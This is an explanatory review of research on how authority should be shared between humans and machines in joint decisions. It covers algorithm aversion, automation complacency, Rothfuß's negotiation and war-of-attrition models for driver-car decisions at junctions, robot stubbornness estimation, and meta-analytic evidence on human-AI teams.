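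A desire for agency is only one of several reasons people reject algorithms, according to *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024). If so, designers should be able to increase acceptance without giving people the last word, and some experiments suggest they can. In the five studies of *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025), with 1,167 participants, people used an algorithm more when it was labelled "learning" to emphasise that its predictions improved over time. *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts* (2024) found that showing people how accurate human and algorithmic forecasts were could cancel the effect that feedback otherwise had on their choice between them.

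Better results don't always persuade people, however. Collier and colleagues cite a study in which users could set how a robot blended its commands with theirs. The users chose settings that performed worse than the optimal one, even after trying the optimal one. In another study Collier and colleagues cite, how much help people wanted seemed to depend on how well the robot predicted their intentions and how hard they found the task. A machine that leads would probably do best where people find the decision difficult and rarely have reason to disagree. Farhadi and colleagues expect people to become frustrated and lose trust if the machine often overrules them without a clear reason.

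### When people lead only in name

Human leadership can also satisfy people without giving them much real influence, because they may defer to a machine they are free to overrule. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, had people judge defendants accused of various crimes, with support from what they believed was an AI system. The participants made the decisions, but incorrect support still affected their judgement. Jalaeian and colleagues regard even a recommendation as moderately assertive, more so than highlighting information, and advise designers to use the least assertive form that works.

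Drivers can become passive in the same way. Wen and colleagues describe an experiment with three versions of automatic emergency braking. One missed half of the potential collisions, one was meant to catch them all, and one caught them but also raised false alarms. Drivers with the first version were the most engaged and had no collisions. Many drivers with the other two crashed because they did not react in time to dangers the system had not detected. This counts against Inagaki's argument that drivers would not come to rely on emergency braking. The drivers who crashed could have braked at any time, but having the right to act did not keep them ready to do so.

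Sele and Chugunova's participants changed 63% of the forecasts they were allowed to adjust, but their changes were poorly targeted. They adjusted 64% of the more accurate forecasts and 60% of the least accurate quarter. When they changed a forecast, they moved it by an average of 11.3 percentiles if its error was small and 9.6 if it was large. They had little chance of doing better, because they had the same facts as the algorithm and never learned the students' true results. Many people who oversee real algorithms are in a similar position.

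People who could adjust the forecasts were more confident in the ones they submitted than people who could not (48 versus 41 points out of 100), although their forecasts were slightly less accurate. A company that judged this design by how users felt would have kept the right to adjust and missed the loss of accuracy. To find out whether human leadership also makes decisions safer, the company would have to plant errors in the machine's proposals and count how many its users correct.

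## Would human and machine decide better as equals?

A human who leads may catch the machine's errors, but may also ignore the machine when it is right. *Adaptive Negotiation Model for Human-Machine Interaction on Decision Level* (Rothfuß, Ayllon and colleagues, 2020) gives examples of machines that have more information than their users. Radar and links between cars can reveal traffic far beyond the driver's view, and infrared sensors could give a firefighter in an exoskeleton vital details of the surroundings. All this data could overwhelm the person, so the machine has to condense it, and a condensed recommendation is easy to dismiss. A machine that leads may likewise ignore the human when the human is right, as the lorry in the junction example showed.

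Rothfuß wants both partners to be able to resist, because a fixed leader settles every conflict the same way, whether the follower has a slight preference or a great deal at stake. If neither leads, each can hold out for its own option and, by how long it does so, give the other some idea of how much it stands to lose.

Rothfuß developed two models of such a process. In both, human and machine choose from a few options without knowing how the other scores them. Either can propose another option at any time but cannot withdraw a proposal. They reach agreement as soon as both have proposed the same option.

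### Negotiating against a deadline

In the negotiation model, each partner has a minimum acceptable score, which falls as the deadline approaches:

minimum at time t = highest score × (1 − (t/T)^(1/ε))

T is the deadline and ε is the concession rate. If ε is 1, the minimum falls in a straight line. A higher ε makes it fall early, and a lower one keeps it high until shortly before the deadline. When the minimum reaches the score of the next-best option, the partner proposes that option. It therefore proposes an option with score u at

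t = T × (1 − u/highest score)^ε

At the city junction described earlier, the deadline is 9 seconds. The car starts by proposing the right turn, and its score for going straight on is 0.57 of its highest. It will agree to go straight on after 3.9 seconds if its ε is 1, but only after 7.6 seconds if its ε is 0.2. A driver who prefers to go straight on and has an ε of 1 would accept the right turn after 7.2 seconds. The pair therefore go straight on if the car's ε is 1 and turn right if it is 0.2. A manufacturer could make a supposedly equal car prevail in most disagreements by choosing a low ε.

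The car can also adapt to the driver by estimating the priorities and concession rate mentioned earlier. It starts with all combinations equally probable and uses Bayes' rule to update them. Silence is informative too, since a driver who hasn't moved after six seconds is unlikely to be someone who concedes early. The car then looks for the concession rate that maximises

final score × β^(time to agreement)

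where β, between 0 and 1, determines how much the car "dislikes" a long argument. Suppose it expects to get the right turn (score 1) after 8 seconds, or can settle for going straight on (0.57) at once. With β at 0.95, holding out is worth 0.66, so the car holds out. With β at 0.9, holding out is worth only 0.43, so the car gives in immediately.

This model guarantees an agreement before the deadline if the car's least favourite option scores above zero, because the car will eventually propose every option. But a driver who notices this only has to wait for the car to propose the option they want, and Rothfuß acknowledges that people could presumably take advantage of the guarantee.

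### Holding out until waiting costs too much

The other model comes from biology. In 1974 John Maynard Smith described conflicts between animals as a "war of attrition", in which both sides lose more the longer they hold out, until one gives up. Neither side knows how much the prize is worth to the other, but both know how such values are distributed in general.

In Rothfuß's version, a partner's stake δ is the difference between the scores of its preferred option and its next-best one. It should keep holding out as long as the expected gain from waiting another moment (δ times the chance that the other side gives in during that moment) exceeds the cost of that moment. With two options, this leads to giving in at time

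τ = c⁻¹( ∫₀^δ x f(x)/(1 − F(x)) dx )

Here c(t) is the total cost of disagreeing for a time t, and c⁻¹ converts a cost back into a time. The function f(x) describes how common stakes of size x are on the other side, and F(x) is the proportion of those stakes smaller than x. The fraction f(x)/(1 − F(x)) therefore measures how likely an opponent who is still holding out is to have a stake close to x and be about to give in.

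The formula becomes simple if all stakes between 0 and 1 are equally common. Rothfuß suggests a cost that rises with the square of time and, at the deadline, roughly equals the largest possible difference in score. With a deadline of 9 seconds, that gives

τ = 9 × √(−ln(1 − δ) − δ)

| Stake δ | Gives in after |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.4 s |
| 0.5 | 4.0 s |
| 0.8 | 8.1 s |
| 0.9 | 10.7 s, which is after the deadline |

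The partner with more at stake wins, and if both follow the rule, neither can do better on average by waiting for a different length of time. No fixed leader can offer this advantage, but it depends on the two scales being comparable. A car may measure its stake in minutes and a driver in annoyance, and the mathematics does not ensure that 0.5 means the same to both. The penalty for waiting is also artificial, because the car keeps moving towards the junction while the two disagree.

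If there are more than two options, each new proposal starts another round. Each side treats the current round as the last, since people seldom think many moves ahead. A partner that has just given in has learned that the other's stake is larger than its own was, and considers this when deciding how long to hold out in the next round.

If the two have not agreed by the deadline, the human decides in the negotiating design and the machine decides in the war of attrition, so their authority is equal only until then.

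### Do people concede as the models predict?

Before building the models into a car, Rothfuß checked them on 27 people. Pairs of people were supposed to negotiate with each other, but the pandemic prevented this, so each participant negotiated with a program at home. They had 12 seconds to agree with it on one of four options, which were worth between one and seven points to them, and they scored nothing without an agreement.

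People mostly held out, with an average concession rate of about 0.2, and some conceded only in the last second. In the 62 rounds with enough concessions to analyse, both models matched the timing to within about 0.4 seconds on average. This is a weak test of the war of attrition model, because its cost curve had two adjustable parameters and each round supplied only two or three concessions to fit. With a single curve for all participants, the average error rose to 4.4 seconds, over a third of the time available. A car that uses the same curve for every driver will therefore often mispredict when its own driver will concede.

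### A robot that yields to stubborn people

*Reacting on human stubbornness in human-machine trajectory planning* (Schneider, Straky and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot whose concessions depend on the person's behaviour rather than on elapsed time. The robot is meant to accompany patients through a hospital. It is physically linked to the patient, and a sensor measures how hard the patient pulls or pushes. The two have to agree on a path rather than pick one of a few options, so they can settle on a path between the two they prefer.

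The robot estimates stubbornness separately for speed and turning. For turning, the formula is

stubbornness = (force/maximum force) × (1 − gap/largest possible gap)

The gap is the difference between the turn the person wanted a moment ago and the turn the robot is making now. The robot averages a value based on this estimate over the last few steps and lowers its minimum acceptable score as the average rises, so it gives way to a stubborn person and takes the lead with a compliant one. Ordinary tit-for-tat would do the opposite and could leave the two deadlocked, because the robot would respond to stubbornness by being stubborn itself.

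A simulated person and robot walked down a corridor, and the person wanted to avoid a puddle. The person's sideways force rose from 3 to 4 and then 5 newtons, and their estimated stubbornness rose from about 0.33 to 0.5. The robot's minimum fell from 1 to about 0.5, and the robot moved half a metre aside before returning to its own path. The person's force was scripted and did not respond to what the robot did. Schneider and colleagues say they still have to validate their estimates of stubbornness and of what the person wants.

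They also give two reasons for the formula, one of which contradicts it. They first assume that people become more stubborn the further the robot departs from their wishes, but in the formula a larger gap reduces the estimate. They later explain that a person who tolerates a gap without pushing harder is being slightly compliant, which is plausible but is a different assumption.

Force is also a questionable measure of how much a patient cares. A frail patient who badly wants to avoid the puddle may push less hard than a strong one with a mild preference, so the robot would yield least to some of the people it is supposed to help. Measuring force relative to each patient's strength would be fairer.

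### The driving experiment

The best evidence on equal authority comes from the driving simulator study described earlier. Rothfuß had 33 people (27 men and six women, with an average age of 29) drive through a grid of 12 by 8 junctions four times, each time with a different design. The human led in one design and the car led in another. In the other two, they settled decisions by negotiation or by a war of attrition. The order varied, and participants didn't know which design they had. Rothfuß rotated the map between drives so that they would not recognise the grid.

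At each junction, a driver who knew only the local traffic had up to 9 seconds to settle on a direction with a car that knew the whole route but was sometimes wrong locally. Rothfuß placed cars, vans, buses and lorries to create three kinds of situation, counting a preference as strong if the best direction seemed at least 11 seconds quicker than the next best:

| Situation | Junctions in the grid | Junctions on the fastest route |
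|---|---|---|
| Both have strong, opposite preferences | 29 | 6 |
| One has a strong preference, the other hardly any | 33 | 8 |
| Both prefer the same direction | 30 | 3 |

Participants had to reach the destination as quickly as possible. After each junction, the screen showed how much longer their choice took than the best route. At the end of each drive, they rated the cooperation on scales from 1 to 5.

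Both equal designs did better than both leader designs on travel time, satisfaction and trust, and participants also found them more intuitive. The question on trust was about how reliable the car's behaviour was. The table gives the p-values for each pair of designs. A p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the one observed if the designs were alike, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant.

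| Designs compared | Travel time | Satisfaction | Trust | Intuitive | Transparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation and human lead | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.022 | 0.016 |
| War of attrition and human lead | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.003 | 0.026 |
| Negotiation and machine lead | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.004 | 1 |
| War of attrition and machine lead | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 1 |
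| Human lead and machine lead | 0.042 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.304 |
| Negotiation and war of attrition | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The differences in travel time were large. The main test result implies that a randomly chosen drive with an equal design would take less time than one with a leader design about nine times in ten.

Human leadership did better than the equal designs only on transparency, which makes sense because a driver who leads always knows whose choice will go ahead.

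Participants called the leader designs "frustrating" and "strenuous". They found the car "too dominant" and "unresponsive to suggestions" when it led, and criticised it for "taking no responsibility" when they led themselves. They described the equal designs as "pleasant" and "trustworthy", and noticed a "will to compromise".

This counts against the claim that people accept machines more when they keep the final decision. These drivers made the final decision at every junction in the human-led car, but were less satisfied with it than with a car that could overrule them when time ran out.

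### Why the equal designs may have won

The task strongly favoured pooling information. The car was misinformed at 14 of the 29 junctions where the partners had strong, opposite preferences, so a fixed leader who never gave way, human or machine, would probably have been wrong at about half of them. That is almost the worst case for fixed leadership. If the car had been misinformed at only two, it would have been right at the other 27 by insisting every time, and negotiation could have added little. Rothfuß designed the task this way because cooperation can help only if neither partner always decides better. The result therefore applies to drives where each partner regularly knows something important that the other doesn't.

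A more serious problem is that the experiment had no well-informed human leader. The human-led car showed which turn it preferred but not how many seconds that turn would save. In the equal designs, the driver could partly infer this from how long the car resisted. A display reading "right: 20 seconds faster" would have given this information more directly and left the human in charge. Rothfuß left out decision support on the grounds that the situations were too clear for it to help, but drivers who could not see past the next junction lacked this information.

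The test also found no difference between the two equal designs, although one gave the human the final say at the deadline and the other gave it to the machine. This doesn't prove that there is no difference, but it suggests that the final say mattered less than the exchange before it. If so, a human leader and a machine follower that argues its case might do just as well as equals.

The satisfaction ratings also need some caution. Within participants, satisfaction and lost time had an average correlation of −0.81, so people were happier with the designs that lost them less time. After every junction, the screen showed them how much time they had lost. On a real journey, drivers don't learn how long the other route would have taken, so a car that challenges their choices might be less popular than it was in the experiment.

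It might also become tiring. Junctions were 14.5 seconds apart without traffic, and each decision could take 12 of those seconds, including a countdown. People who tolerated this for less than an hour in a laboratory might not want it on their commute.

Rothfuß used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which is meant for independent groups, but the same 33 people drove with all four designs. The Friedman test, which compares each person's results across the designs, would have been more suitable. The differences in travel time are so large that they would very probably remain significant under that test. Results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 are less certain, including both results that favour human leadership on transparency.

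The thesis is also inconsistent in places. Rothfuß writes in the discussion that the two leader designs did not differ significantly in travel time, and takes this as a sign that the machine-led car was a fair competitor, but the table gives p = 0.042. Rothfuß also describes human leadership as significantly more transparent than all the other designs, but the p-value for the comparison with machine leadership is 0.304. The test statistic for travel time is 72.1 when the designs are pooled into two groups but 64.8 for the four designs separately. Splitting groups can't lower this statistic if the data are the same, so at least one figure must be wrong. Both are far above the threshold for significance, so the main finding doesn't depend on which one is wrong.

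The thesis concludes that people evidently prefer to interact as equals. *Human-Machine Cooperative Decision Making Outperforms Individualism and Autonomy* (Rothfus, Worner and colleagues, 2023), a journal article on the experiment, says in its abstract only that it "may be beneficial" to design machines as equal partners, which fits the evidence better than the stronger claim in its title.

### Negotiating with a search-and-rescue robot

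Rothfuß also tried the negotiation model on a simulated mobile robot, working with a robotics laboratory at the University of Birmingham. Ten experienced operators had to get the robot through a disaster site. Operator and robot had to decide together whether the robot would steer itself or the operator would steer it by remote control.

The researchers created situations in which the operator's decisions and those of the robot's software could conflict. Operators had to leave the planned route to inspect victims, which the software counted as poor driving. In other places, noise degraded the robot's sensors or the operator had to add three-digit numbers.

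The new design was compared with an existing system by Chiou and colleagues, not with a fixed human leader. In the existing system, the robot and the operator could both switch modes at any time. If the robot took over while the operator was inspecting a victim, the operator switched back, and the two could keep overriding each other for some time. The new design gave them up to four seconds to agree before the mode changed.

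| Average per run | With negotiation | Without negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 38.8 | 51.7 |
| Time to finish | 231 s | 238 s |

Ten operators are too few for firm conclusions, but the collision results are fairly consistent. Seven operators had fewer collisions with negotiation, three had the same number and none had more. Workload was lower for eight. Six were faster, three were slower and one was equally fast, a split that could easily be due to chance.

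The improvement probably came about because fighting over the controls is dangerous. Without negotiation, 12 of the 18 collisions happened during such a fight, whereas with negotiation only one of the eight happened while the partners were negotiating. Both systems let either partner start a change of mode, so the study shows that partners with equal rights need a procedure for disagreeing, but not that they do better than a pair led by the human.

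In fact, the negotiating robot was close to having a human leader. Its scores for the two modes could never differ by more than 0.8, so its falling minimum always reached the lower score before the four seconds were up. An operator who held out would therefore get the mode he or she wanted. At least four of the ten operators asked to get control immediately whenever they requested it, without giving the robot the same privilege. Others wanted the robot to understand that they were looking for victims, so that it would stop raising the same objection. One warned that an operator concentrating on the task could miss a negotiation altogether.

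### Should the human or the machine judge first?

Partners who compare their views also need an order in which to state them. Söffker and Shyshova (2025), in *Reliability or ethics*, argue that people have mostly justified the human's last word on moral and legal grounds, and ask how it affects reliability. They point out that even a fully automated decision contains human choices, because people designed and trained the system months earlier. But those people could not know the particular situation, and knowing it is much of what a human who is present can contribute.

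Söffker and Shyshova present first results from a study in which people recognised objects in road traffic under time pressure. In an "AI-first" arrangement, the AI marks objects and the human checks them. In a "human-first" one, the human judges alone, the AI then analyses the scene, and the human reconsiders if the two differ. The AI working alone did best. People working without AI made errors in about 15% of cases when they had six or eight seconds, and in 20% when they had five.

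Judging second is quicker for the human, who only has to confirm or correct. But people who have already seen the AI's answer no longer give an independent opinion, and independence is what makes disagreement informative. Suppose that the human is wrong in 15% of cases and the AI in 5%, that their errors are unrelated, and that every answer is simply right or wrong. If the human judges first, the two disagree in 18.5% of cases, and the AI is right in 77% of those. The error rate then depends on how the human settles the disagreements:

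| How the human settles disagreements | Final error rate |
|---|---|
| Always keeps own answer | 15% |
| Always accepts the AI's answer | 5% |
| Picks the right answer 77% of the time | 5% |
| Picks the right answer 90% of the time | 2.6% |

The human improves on this AI's decisions only if they settle more than 77% of disagreements correctly. That is hard for someone who is the weaker judge overall, though a person with separate information, such as a clear view of a lorry, may well do it. If the AI goes first and the human tends to agree with it, they will disagree less often, and some of the AI's errors will go unchecked.

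Rothfuß's drivers also chose before they saw the car's preference, so each conflict at a junction was a real difference between two separate judgements.

### How human-AI teams perform across many tasks

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone (the standardised difference was −0.23). The losses appeared mainly in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as text, gave better results.

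Whether working together helped depended most on which partner was stronger alone. In one experiment on recognising birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, on detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

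In nearly all of these experiments, the human received the AI's output and then made the final decision. The disappointing average therefore mostly describes human leaders with an advisor and provides little evidence about equal partners. It partly supports Rothfuß's complaint that a leader can waste the follower's knowledge, since people weaker than the AI often made the result worse by overruling it.

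It also suggests why the simulated drives went so well. Driver and car each had information that the other lacked, and neither was the better judge at every junction. Many decisions aren't like that. The experiments in the review date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has become much more capable since then, so the human is now the stronger partner in fewer tasks. Where the machine is better and the human has no separate information, equal authority would still let the human's weaker judgement prevail in some disagreements.
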